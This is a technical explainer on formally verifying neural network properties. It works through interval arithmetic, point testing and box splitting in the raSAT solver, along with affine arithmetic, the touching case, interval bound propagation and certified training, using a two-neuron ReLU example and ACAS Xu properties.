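# Verifying neural network properties with intervals, point samples and box splitting

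## What does it mean to verify a property of a neural network?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified, and neural network verification applies this to trained networks. Given a network and a region of possible inputs, a verifier tries to prove that a statement about the outputs holds for every input in the region, or to find an input for which it is false. Interest in the problem grew as engineers proposed networks for tasks such as avoiding collisions between aircraft, and as researchers found that imperceptible changes to an image could make a network label it differently.

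One general procedure for such problems comes from solvers for polynomial constraints. It computes a guaranteed range for a function over a box of inputs, tests some points inside the box, and splits the box into smaller ones if neither step proves or disproves the property. How well this works for neural networks depends on the functions inside the network and on how close the property is to being false.

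### Networks, boxes and properties

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another by alternating two operations. An affine map multiplies the numbers by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant, the bias. An activation function then acts on each resulting number separately; without it, the network would be a single affine map. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, write the network as f_L ∘ σ_(L−1) ∘ … ∘ σ_1 ∘ f_1, where each f_i is an affine map W_i x + b_i and each σ_i is a layer of activations. Each position in a layer is a neuron. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes as off for negative inputs, when it outputs 0, and on otherwise, when it outputs the input unchanged.

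Verification starts after training, when the weights and biases no longer change. Nothing about the function is hidden. The trouble is that hundreds of neurons can switch on and off in a huge number of combinations, and nobody can read the network's behaviour off the formula. With two neurons one still can:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

This running example is a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Between 0 and 1 the second neuron is off, so f(x) = x. Between 1 and 2 both neurons are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of f on [0, 2] is therefore [0, 1], and f reaches its maximum at every point from 1 to 2.

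A property is a claim about a network's outputs for every input in a given region, usually a box. A box is a set of inputs with a lower and an upper limit on each input variable, such as the interval [0, 2]. With two variables, a box is a rectangle. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) expresses a property as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, where every input that meets the first must produce an output that meets the second. Two true properties of the running example, "f is at most 1.25" and "f is at most 1", are enough for most purposes.

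A more serious example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes that mapped sensor readings to advice, and they explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove things about prototypes of these networks. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs and five outputs. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the advice with the lowest score wins. One of their rules covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" when:

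- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians;
- the intruder's relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, close to the maximum of π;
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second;
- the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

The largest permitted heading and speeds bound the open-ended ranges, so together the ranges form a five-dimensional box. The property requires that, for every input in this box, the score for "clear of conflict" is not the smallest of the five. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 of the networks they checked, in just under eight hours of total computing time.

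Local robustness is the property that researchers study most, especially for image classifiers. A network is locally robust at an input x, with radius δ, if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. Those inputs form a box centred on x with sides of length 2δ. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five points on an ACAS Xu network. At one of them, they found an input with a different label at δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists at δ = 0.025, so the threshold lies between these values. Other ways of measuring distance give other shapes. Alexandr and colleagues use straight-line distance, which gives a ball. One can enclose a ball in a box and verify the box, but the proof must then also cover the box's corners, which lie outside the ball.

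Robustness reduces to the same kind of question as the running example. If c is the correct class, then for every other class c′, the score of c minus the score of c′ must stay positive over the box. Each difference is a single function with a single limit, zero.

The choice of box is a modelling decision, and a proof covers only that box. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark whose inputs are numerical encodings of sentences. Each box is the smallest one that contains the encodings of a sentence's reworded versions. A proof for such a box has to cover every point in it, including points that may correspond to no sentence, and may still miss a rewording that nobody generated.

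### Two ways to settle a property

A counterexample is an input in the region for which the property fails, and a single one is enough to disprove the property. For example, f(1) = 1 disproves the claim that f is at most 0.9. Checking a counterexample takes only one run of the network. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample to a rule about aircraft with a large vertical separation. On that input, the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

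Testing cannot prove that a property holds. Evaluating the running example at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 gives 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. This is an under-approximation: a set of outputs that the network actually reaches, which may leave others out. The smallest and largest of these outputs happen to be the ends of the true range, but the five tests cannot show that. Adding three more ReLU neurons with very large weights can give the network a spike of height 1 somewhere between 1 and 2, only a millionth wide. "f is at most 1" is then false, but a million points drawn at random from [0, 2] would all miss the spike about 61% of the time. More tests help, but they cannot rule out a violation in the gaps between tested points unless we also know how fast the function can change from one point to the next. For this reason, Katz and colleagues judged that the 1.5 million simulated encounters developers had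 run on ACAS Xu were not enough to rule out faults in its networks.

Spikes also occur in benchmarks. SoundnessBench, part of the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, contains properties with planted counterexamples that the usual search methods have difficulty finding.

To prove a property, we have to show that it holds for every input. The standard way is to compute an over-approximation, a range that certainly contains every true output and possibly other values too. Suppose some method shows that the outputs of the running example lie within [−0.2, 1.2]. This proves that f is at most 1.25, without evaluating f at any point. It doesn't settle whether f is at most 1, because the range includes 1.2, which could be a real output or an artefact of a loose calculation. In this example f never reaches 1.2, but we can't tell that from the range alone.

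This is why over-approximation proves properties but does not refute them, except when the whole computed range lies beyond the limit. Every input in the box is then a counterexample. This settles a question about a small box quickly, but testing any single input from the box would also have refuted the property.

How precise the range must be depends on the margin, the distance between the worst true output in the region and the limit set by the property. The property "f is at most 1.25" has a margin of 0.25, so any upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by no more than 0.25 proves it. The property "f is at most 1" has a margin of zero. This is a touching case, so only an exact upper bound can prove it. Plain interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of numbers, is too loose on the whole box [0, 2] to prove either property. For a classifier, Alexandr and colleagues define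 the worst-case margin as the correct class's smallest lead over any other class anywhere in the region, and a positive value certifies robustness.

### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

Most verifiers pose the problem as a search for a counterexample and report the result using terms from logic solvers. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property is proved.

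The usual file format for such questions, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formalizes, works the same way. A query lists the limits on the inputs and then the output condition that would count as a violation. For the ACAS Xu rule, the limits are the five input ranges, and the violation is that the score for "clear of conflict" is no larger than any of the other four. For robustness, the violation is that at least one rival class wins.

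When the maximum of f equals the limit, the verdict depends on whether the query uses > or ≥. The property "f is at most 1" is violated when f(x) > 1, and no x in [0, 2] achieves that, so the verdict is unsat. If the query uses f(x) ≥ 1 instead, x = 1 satisfies it and the verdict becomes sat. With a limit of 1.25, both signs give unsat because f never reaches 1.25.

Many tools need a third verdict, unknown. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) returns 1 if it proves robustness, −1 if it finds an input with a different label, and 0 if the attempt is inconclusive. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, first searches for a counterexample, then computes an over-approximation of the outputs, and returns unknown if neither is conclusive.

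A verification method is sound if its definite verdicts, sat and unsat, are always correct. It is complete if it always ends with a definite verdict. Definitions of completeness vary slightly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) calls an algorithm complete if it always terminates, which is equivalent when "unknown" is not an allowed answer. *FAME* (2026) uses the word only for methods that can certify every true property.

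Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound. SobolBox, another competition entry, gives up soundness. It samples and optimises to estimate the smallest and largest outputs, and returns unsat if those estimates rule out a violation. Its output ranges are under-approximations, and its description in the competition report calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The scoring discourages guessing. Ladner and colleagues give 10 points for a correct verdict, nothing for unknown or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong one.

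Complete methods usually take longer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the standard approach, which runs an incomplete bounding method inside a branch-and-bound search. The search repeats the bounding on smaller and smaller parts of the problem until it has decided every part. A guarantee that the search will end does not limit how long it takes. Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues built for ReLU networks, is complete in theory, but it timed out on one ACAS Xu rule altogether and on another for 4 of the 45 networks.

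### Three classes of activation function

Whether a method for polynomial constraints applies to a network, and with what guarantee, depends mainly on the activation function.

Some activations are polynomials, most commonly the square, x². It is mainly used for computing on encrypted data, because encryption schemes that let a server work on data without decrypting it cannot evaluate a function like ReLU directly. In *Activate Me!*, Njungle and Kinsy (2025) got 99.4% accuracy with the square in a small image classifier but found ReLU more suitable in a deeper one. Sums, products and compositions of polynomials are polynomials, so the output of a network with polynomial activations is a polynomial in the inputs. Its degree can double with every layer of squares, so it can reach 64 after six layers.

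ReLU is piecewise linear, which means that it consists of straight pieces. It is not a polynomial. A polynomial that equals 0 for all negative x has infinitely many roots and must be 0 everywhere, and ReLU is not. But polynomial conditions can define it exactly. As Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, set out, y = ReLU(x) holds precisely when

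y ≥ 0, y − x ≥ 0 and y(y − x) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or x, and the two inequalities pick whichever is larger. To describe a whole network, one adds a variable and a set of these conditions for each neuron. The question whether the running example can exceed 1 then turns into a polynomial problem in three variables. Find x, u and v such that:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 2;
- u ≥ 0, u − x ≥ 0 and u(u − x) = 0, which make u equal to ReLU(x);
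- v ≥ 0, v − x + 1 ≥ 0 and v(v − x + 1) = 0, which make v equal to ReLU(x − 1);
- u − v > 1.

The translation is exact, but it adds variables. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, and its polynomial description has at least 305 variables. The same function can also be described in more than one way. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (2023) builds a clipped ReLU by nesting one ReLU inside another, which gives ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) when the clipping level is 1. This is the same function as the running example, but its form matters for bounding methods because they work through the formula step by step.

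Sigmoid and tanh are transcendental activations built from the exponential function. Sigmoid is eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh is a similar curve from −1 to 1. No finite set of polynomial conditions defines either of them, so a polynomial method has to use an enclosure, a region that contains the curve. Detailleur and colleagues give a simple one for y = tanh(x): y + 1 ≥ 0, 1 − y ≥ 0 and y(x − y) ≥ 0. At x = 1 these conditions allow every y from 0 to 1, while the true value is about 0.76. The enclosure can be tightened, for instance with a polynomial that approximates tanh plus a bound on its error, as in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026). A property proved for the enclosure also holds for the real network, but a violation found in the enclosure may be spurious, so one has to check it by running the network on that input.

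## How does interval evaluation with point testing and box splitting work on polynomial constraints?

One implementation of this procedure is raSAT, a solver for polynomial constraints that Vu Xuan Tung, To Van Khanh and Mizuhito Ogawa developed at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Given a box and a list of polynomials f₁, …, f_m, it looks for a point in the box at which every f_j is greater than 0. When a network's output g is a polynomial, a verification question fits this form. To check that g never exceeds a limit L, we ask whether g − L > 0 has a solution in the box, which would be a counterexample.

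### The raSAT loop

*raSAT* (To and Ogawa, 2013) describes the procedure as a loop over boxes. Each pass takes one box from a list and has up to three steps.

1. **Interval evaluation.** Interval arithmetic starts from the range of each variable. To add two ranges, it adds their lower limits and adds their upper limits. To subtract, it pairs opposite limits: [0, 2] − [1, 3] is [−3, 1], because the smallest difference is 0 − 3 and the largest is 2 − 1. A product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products that pair a limit of one range with a limit of the other. This gives a lower and an upper bound for every f_j. If all the lower bounds are above 0, the constraints are IA-valid on the box (IA stands for interval arithmetic). Every point of the box is then a solution, and the answer is sat. If at least one upper bound is 0 or less, the constraints are IA-UNSAT. No point of the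 box is a solution, and the loop discards it.
2. **Point testing.** If the bounds decide nothing, the loop evaluates the polynomials at a few points of the box. A point that satisfies every constraint gives the result Test-SAT, and the answer is sat. If no tested point does, the result is Test-UNSAT, which proves nothing about the other points.
3. **Splitting.** The loop cuts the box into smaller boxes and puts them back on the list.

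If the loop discards every box, the answer is unsat. So that it doesn't run forever, the loop stops splitting a box when all the sides are shorter than a set length. If boxes of that size remain undecided at the end, the answer is unknown.

The boxes are open, meaning they exclude their edges, so a cut at x = 1 drops the points with x = 1. The cut can't remove every solution in a box, because the constraints are strict and polynomials are continuous. If a point on the cut satisfies f_j > 0 for every j, so do points just beside it.

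*SMT for Polynomial Constraints and Its Applications* (To, 2013) traces a run of raSAT on x³ − x² + y − 1.99 > 0, with x and y between −1 and 3. Neither the interval bounds nor the test points decide the whole box, so raSAT halves both ranges. It then tries the quarter where x and y lie between −1 and 1, cannot decide that either, splits it into four unit boxes and discards all four. Later, in the box where x and y lie between 1 and 2, a test point at about x = 1.49 and y = 1.40 gives the polynomial a value of about 0.5, so raSAT returns sat.

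### The loop on the running example

The running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) on [0, 2], is not a polynomial, but the loop only needs a way to bound it. ReLU never decreases, so it maps the range [a, b] to [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]. On [0, 2], the first neuron has the range [0, 2] and the second has the range [0, 1]. Subtracting these intervals bounds f by [−1, 2], while its true range is [0, 1].

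The property "f is at most 0.9" is false, but the bounds on [0, 2] neither prove nor refute it. The 2013 version of raSAT tests two values per variable, one from each half of its range. Any value between 1 and 2 gives f = 1, so the first pass finds a counterexample. Without testing, the loop would need a box on which the lower bound of f exceeds 0.9, which takes five halvings, to width 1/16.

For the property "f is at most 1.25", the point tests find no violation, and the loop splits the box. On [0, 1] the second neuron is off, the range is exactly [0, 1], and the property holds. On a box [a, a + w] inside [1, 2], the neurons have the ranges [a, a + w] and [a − 1, a − 1 + w], so the computed range of f is [1 − w, 1 + w], although f is exactly 1 throughout. The upper bound falls to 1.25 when w is 1/4. The loop therefore proves the property with four splits and nine evaluations, ending with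 [0, 1] and four boxes of width 1/4.

The property "f is at most 1" is also true, but the loop never proves it. The upper bound 1 + w is above 1 on every box inside [1, 2], however narrow, and no test point violates the property. So each round of halving doubles the number of undecided boxes until they reach the threshold, and the loop returns "unknown".

Properties between these two need more boxes as the margin shrinks. Proving that f is at most 1.001 requires boxes no wider than 0.001, and repeated halving produces 1,024 of them on [1, 2]. With several inputs, the loop may have to split each input's range this finely, and the total number of boxes is then the product of the counts for each input.

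### The dependency problem

The surplus w occurs because x appears in both neurons, and interval arithmetic lets it take its largest value in one and its smallest in the other. Researchers call this general weakness the dependency problem. For example, x − x is always 0, but for x in [2, 4] interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2].

Vu, To and Ogawa's 2016 paper *raSAT*, on a later version of the solver, uses the example h = x³ − 2xy, with x in [0, 2] and y in [1, 3]. Plain intervals put x³ in [0, 8] and 2xy in [0, 12], so h lies in [−12, 8]. The true range is narrower, [−4√2, 4]. For any fixed x, h falls as y grows, so its minimum is at y = 3, where h = x³ − 6x is lowest at x = √2. Its maximum is at y = 1, where h = x³ − 2x is highest at x = 2.

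Affine arithmetic reduces the loss by keeping track of where each uncertainty came from. It writes x as 1 + ε₁ and y as 2 + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Multiplying out gives

h = −3 − ε₁ − 2ε₂ + 3ε₁² + ε₁³ − 2ε₁ε₂.

Here the 3ε₁ from x³ and the −4ε₁ from −2xy mostly cancel, which cannot happen with plain intervals. Products of error terms still have to be approximated, and versions of affine arithmetic differ in how they do this. One version, AF2, replaces ε₁² with a new term between 0 and 1 and combines the other products into a single term between −1 and 1. To and Ogawa's own version, the Chebyshev affine interval, uses the fact that ε² always lies between |ε| − 1/4 and |ε|, so it preserves the dependence of ε₁² on ε₁.

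| Method | Range of x³ − 2xy | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−12, 8] | 20 |
| AF2 | [−9, 6] | 15 |
| Chebyshev affine interval | [−8, 4.5] | 12.5 |
| True range | [−4√2, 4] | about 9.7 |

In To's run, plain interval arithmetic gives x³ − x² + y − 1.99 an upper bound of 0.01 on the box where x and y lie between 0 and 1, so the box would have had to be split. AF2 gives an upper bound of −0.49, which shows that the polynomial is negative throughout the box and makes the split unnecessary.

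Affine forms, whose geometric counterpart is the zonotope, do not always give tighter ranges than plain intervals. For xy with x in [2, 4] and y in [0, 2], plain intervals give the exact range [0, 8], while the basic affine form gives [−2, 8]. Later versions of raSAT therefore try plain intervals first, use the affine form AF2 if the result is inconclusive, and keep the overlap of the two ranges.

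### Shrinking boxes backwards from the constraints

raSAT builds on an older technique, interval constraint propagation, which also evaluates and splits boxes. Between the two it uses the constraints to cut away parts of a box that cannot contain a solution. Vu (2018), in *SMT Solving for Polynomial Constraints*, explains it with x² + xy − 4 < 0, for x in [−3, 1] and y in [−4, −2]. Going forwards, x² lies in [0, 9], xy in [−4, 12] and the whole expression in [−8, 17]. The constraint allows only values below 0, so x² + xy can be at most 4. Since x² is at least 0, xy can be at most 4 too. With y no higher than −2, this forces x to be at least −2, and the range of x shrinks from [−3, 1] to [−2, 1]. The step removes no solutions. The solver repeats it until the box stops changing, and splits only then.

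On the running example, this can replace splitting. Let u and v be the outputs of the two neurons, and suppose the property "f is at most 1.25" is violated, so that u − v > 1.25. Since v is at least 0, u must exceed 1.25, and since u is at most 2, v must be below 0.75. This leaves x between 1.25 and 1.75. On this smaller box, v is at least 0.25 and u is at most 1.75, so the same reasoning requires both x > 1.5 and x < 1.5. No x satisfies both, so the property holds.

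For the property "f is at most 1", backward shrinking cuts [0, 2] down to [1, 2] and then stops. On any box [a, a + w] inside [1, 2], it derives only x > a and x < a + w from u − v > 1, and the box already guarantees both.

Two other solvers, iSAT3 and dReal, also use interval constraint propagation, and Vu compares their designs with raSAT's. iSAT3 breaks each polynomial into elementary equations such as y = x², with a new variable for each intermediate result. It includes the interval bounds in its logical search, so when a box fails, it can record the reason and avoid other boxes that would fail in the same way. Vu did not adopt this design because the new equations limit point testing. dReal loosens the constraints by a small amount δ, so a positive answer means only that the loosened problem has a solution.

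### What the 2013 theorem guarantees

To and Ogawa proved that the loop is sound and, within limits, complete. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The constraints are strict inequalities f_j > 0, and each variable ranges over a bounded open interval.
- The bounds converge. For every point c of the box and every δ > 0, there is a small enough box around c on which the computed bounds of each f_j stay within δ of f_j(c). Interval arithmetic has this property for polynomials.
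- The splitting is fair. The loop eventually splits the region around every point as finely as necessary, unless it has already decided that region.
- The size threshold is small enough.

Under these conditions, every sat or unsat verdict is correct. If a solution exists, the loop eventually finds one. If none exists and the constraints do not touch, in a sense defined in the proof, the loop eventually reports unsat.

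Soundness follows from the definitions, because interval bounds always include the true values and a test point either satisfies the constraints or does not. If the problem is satisfiable, take a solution c. Applying convergence with δ equal to half the smallest f_j(c) gives a box around c on which every lower bound is positive, so that box is IA-valid. This argument doesn't need test points, which only speed up the search and help choose where to split.

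For an unsatisfiable problem, suppose the smallest of the values f₁(x), …, f_m(x) is negative at every point x of the closed box. This minimum is a continuous function on a closed and bounded set, so it has a largest value −μ, with μ > 0. With δ = μ/2, every point has a small box around it on which some f_j has an upper bound below 0, so the loop can discard that box. Finitely many such boxes cover the whole region, and fair splitting reaches their size after finitely many steps. When the question is whether g exceeds L, μ is the margin of the property.

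To and Ogawa state the last condition differently. They take the set where each f_j is positive, add its boundary, and require that these sets share no point. This is too weak for a single constraint. For example, 2x − x² − 1 equals −(x − 1)², which is never positive on (0, 2), so the set is empty and the condition holds. But plain interval evaluation gives an upper bound above 0 on every box that contains or borders x = 1, so the loop never reaches unsat. The proof works when μ is greater than 0, and here μ is 0.

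The theorem guarantees an answer eventually but sets no limit on the time. There is also no efficient way to work out in advance how small the threshold must be. In Vu's version, raSAT starts with a threshold of 0.125 and, if it reaches no verdict, divides the threshold by 8 and searches again.

### Touching, convergence and equations

The touching case, which To and Ogawa call "kissing", is the main gap in the guarantee. In their example, a solution must lie inside two circles, x² + y² < 4 and (x − 4)² + (y − 3)² < 9. The radii are 2 and 3 and the centres are 5 apart, so the circles meet only at (1.6, 1.2). That point is on both edges, so no solution exists. But both constraints hold with equality there, and some box always contains or borders the point. Unless a cut falls in exactly the right place, the loop keeps splitting boxes around it forever. Vu adds that a solver using floating-point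 numbers generally cannot represent such a point.

In the convergent case, two regions get arbitrarily close but never touch. The constraints y > x + 1/x and y < x, with x > 0, contradict each other, but the gap between their regions shrinks towards 0 as x grows, so no finite collection of boxes separates them. This can happen only when the box is unbounded. If x is at most 1,000, the gap is at least 0.001 and the loop can prove that the constraints have no solution. Network properties usually come with bounded input boxes, so the failure that matters for them is the one where regions touch.

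Interval evaluation can show that an equation g = 0 has no solution in a box by computing a range for g that excludes 0. Interval evaluation and point testing can almost never show that a solution exists, because the computed range would have to be exactly [0, 0] or a test point would have to hit a solution exactly. For example, no rational test point satisfies x² = 2.

raSAT uses the intermediate value theorem instead. If g is positive at one point of a box and negative at another, then it is 0 somewhere on the line between them, because g is continuous. If the remaining inequalities are IA-valid on that box, the whole problem is sat, although the solver never learns where the solution is. With several equations, each needs its own group of variables, and it must change sign between the face of the box where those variables are lowest and the face where they are highest. This takes at least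 as many variables as equations. It also fails when the solution curves touch without crossing, just as it fails on (x − 1)² = 0, whose left side never changes sign.

### Choosing what to test and split

Halving a box along all n variables at once creates 2ⁿ boxes, and testing two values for each of 30 variables takes about a billion points. To's solver limits the testing by taking one constraint at a time. It starts with constraints that involve few variables, keeps only the partial assignments that satisfy them, and extends those to further variables. Vu's version also tests at most 2¹⁰ points per box.

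raSAT, from Vu and Ogawa's group, decides where to split using two measures that come directly from the affine forms. The SAT-likelihood of a constraint h > 0 is the share of the computed range that lies above 0. For x³ − 2xy, AF2 gives the range [−9, 6], so the likelihood is 6/15 = 0.4. The sensitivity of a variable is the absolute value of the coefficient on its error term, here 1 for x and 2 for y. raSAT takes the box that looks most likely to contain a solution, picks the constraint least likely to hold there, and splits the variable to which that constraint is most sensitive.

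These measures are only guides. AF2 selects y, but the Chebyshev form selects x because its largest coefficient, 3, belongs to |ε₁|. For plain intervals x is the better choice, since halving x narrows the combined range of the two halves to [−11, 6], while halving y leaves it at [−12, 8]. Vu and colleagues tried 18 combinations of these measures and random choices, and only the one they adopted did visibly better than chance. On a family of large problems from termination proofs, that combination found 11 solutions, while the others found at most 5.

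### How raSAT compared with other solvers

In early experiments, To and Ogawa tested pairs of constraints built from high powers, with a parameter set close to the value at which the problem changes from sat to unsat. With two variables and degree 22, raSAT took 0.4 seconds on the sat version and 3.2 seconds on the unsat one, while the solver Z3 finished neither within an hour. A high degree adds little time when the solver only evaluates the polynomial, but extra variables add far more. With three variables and degree 4, raSAT solved the sat version almost at once but exceeded the 600-second limit on the unsat version, which Z3 solved in about 11 seconds.

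In 2016 Vu and colleagues compared raSAT with four solvers on a standard benchmark collection, with a limit of 2,500 seconds per problem. Z3 relied on cylindrical algebraic decomposition, an exact method that divides the space into finitely many cells on which no polynomial changes sign. SMT-RAT combined several techniques. These counts are for the problems that contain only inequalities:

| Solver | Sat | Unsat | Total |
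|---|---|---|---|
| raSAT | 2,968 | 1,168 | 4,136 |
| iSAT3 | 2,790 | 1,274 | 4,064 |
| dReal | none (3,637 for loosened constraints) | 1,192 | 1,192 |
| Z3 4.4 | 3,274 | 1,554 | 4,828 |
| SMT-RAT 2.0 | 3,070 | 1,314 | 4,384 |

raSAT found more solutions than iSAT3, the most similar solver in the table, but proved fewer problems unsat. One would expect this from adding test points, although iSAT3 searched only between −1,000 and 1,000 for each variable and the other solvers had no such limit. On 20 unsat problems of degree up to 20, the three interval solvers proved all of them unsat, and Z3 proved 8.

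The touching case appears in the largest family of problems, which comes from proofs about functions such as the exponential and the sine. In that family, raSAT proved 1,138 of the 1,526 unsat problems, while Z3 proved 1,523. To and Ogawa had already traced part of this weakness to touching constraints. The gap was wider on problems with equations, where raSAT solved 4,276 and Z3 solved 5,710.

Vu later combined raSAT with Redlog, a computer algebra system with exact methods that can settle touching cases. On 11,354 problems, raSAT alone solved 8,774 and Redlog alone solved 9,359. The two combined, with a further quick search for solutions, solved 9,462.

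## Is interval bound propagation the same calculation, and why does it need specially trained networks?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the interval evaluation step of the raSAT loop, applied to a network one layer at a time. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives interval arithmetic as another name for it. Unlike the raSAT loop, IBP in its usual form makes one pass over the whole box and stops.

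### Interval arithmetic, layer by layer

A layer first applies an affine map z = Wx + b. Suppose each input x_j lies between l_j and u_j. A positive weight makes its smallest contribution when x_j is at its lower limit, and a negative weight when x_j is at its upper limit. Let W⁺ hold the positive entries of W, with zeros elsewhere, and let W⁻ hold the negative ones. Then:

lower limit of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

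upper limit of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

As with ReLU, any activation σ that never decreases, including sigmoid and tanh, maps the range [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)]. Squaring needs its own rule because x² decreases for x below 0 and increases for x above 0. If the range contains 0, the smallest square is 0 and the largest is the larger of l² and u².

In the running example, the first layer has weights 1 and 1, and the two neurons have the ranges [0, 2] and [0, 1], as before. The output layer has weights 1 and −1, so W⁺ = (1, 0) and W⁻ = (0, −1):

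lower limit = 1 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1

upper limit = 1 × 2 + (−1) × 0 = 2

The raSAT loop computes this same range, [−1, 2], on its first pass. The limits for each first-layer neuron are exact, and the dependency problem arises only at the output.

The result also depends on how the function is written. For a network that computes (x − 1)² on [0, 2], IBP first gives x − 1 in [−1, 1] and then the exact range [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic on the expanded form x² − 2x + 1 gives [−3, 5]. The nested form of the running example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), also gives an exact range, because x appears only once and there is no dependency problem. On [0, 2], 1 − x lies in [−1, 1], the inner ReLU in [0, 1], and the output in [0, 1]. One pass of IBP therefore proves "f is at most 1", the touching case that the raSAT loop never decides in the other form.

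### How fast the bounds grow

It is convenient to describe each range by its centre and its half-width. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use this form because it needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of four. If the centres are μ and the half-widths are h, then an affine layer gives

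new centres = Wμ + b, new half-widths = |W|h,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The half-width of neuron i is therefore the sum of |W_ij| h_j over all its inputs. This is at most the largest input half-width times the sum of the absolute weights in row i. The largest such row sum is the infinity norm of the matrix, written ‖W‖∞. ReLU never widens a range, because its slope is at most 1, and the same holds for tanh and sigmoid. Applying this to every layer gives

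output width ≤ input width × ‖W₁‖∞ × ‖W₂‖∞ × … × ‖W_L‖∞.

In the running example, the norms are 1 and 2, so the limit is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. IBP gives a width of 3, and the true width is 1.

In an ordinary deep network this product is very large. For example, a neuron might have 100 inputs and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, with random signs. The absolute weights sum to 10, so the range can grow tenfold. But contributions with opposite signs mostly cancel in practice. If the inputs move independently by a typical amount d, the neuron moves by about 0.1 × √100 × d = d. After six such layers the interval may be a million times wider, while a typical change is still about d. ReLU narrows some intervals, but even if it halved every one, the width would still grow by a factor of 5⁶, or more than 15,000.

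Splitting the box is impractical for images because they have so many input values. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values per image. Halving every input range would halve the limit on the output width but create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, describe IBP bounds on deep networks as often vacuous, meaning too wide to prove anything.

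Their own remedy is to change the weights by adding a training penalty on a similar product of layer norms. (They use spectral norms, which measure how much a matrix can increase a vector's straight-line length.) In the largest of their networks, which reconstruct images from noisy radio signals, the product fell from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified limit on the average reconstruction error, computed with a method tighter than IBP, fell from above 1 to 0.08.

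### Training on the bounds

Adversarial training, which searches at each step for a harmful change to the image and trains on the result, does not produce networks that are easy to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks with networks of the same architecture that had interval bounds in their training loss. The verifier used branch and bound with far tighter bounds than IBP, and had up to 600 seconds for each of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images. The radii refer to colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

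| Radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial only | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | With interval bounds | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial only | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | With interval bounds | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The adversarially trained network at 2/255 withstands attacks on almost three quarters of the images, but the verifier can prove robustness within ten minutes for only about one in a hundred. Most of the images that withstand the attacks may well be safe.

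Gowal and colleagues' method, which later work builds on, turns IBP into a training signal. For each training image, it computes interval bounds on the scores of all classes over the whole box around the image. It then forms a set of worst-case scores, which combines the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limit for every other class. If the correct class still has the highest score, IBP has certified the image. The training loss is

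κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Both parts use cross-entropy, a standard loss that falls as the correct class pulls ahead of the others.

The worst-case scores can be bad because a real counterexample exists or because the intervals are loose. The loss is the same either way, so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss, reduces both problems. It can shrink the row sums of |W| and make neurons stay off over the whole box, so that they pass on a width of zero. It can also replace a loose way of computing a function with a tight one, such as the first form of the running example with the second. Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt during training until a bound that is weak for arbitrary networks becomes tight for them.

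Gowal and colleagues also tighten the bounds, with little extra computation, by merging the last layer with the property being verified. Suppose the last layer computes two scores from one neuron v in [0, 1], v + 0.5 for the correct class and v for its rival. Bounding the scores separately gives the correct class a lower limit of 0.5 and the rival an upper limit of 1, so the bounds allow the correct class to be 0.5 behind. Subtracting the two formulas first cancels v and gives the correct class a lead of exactly 0.5.

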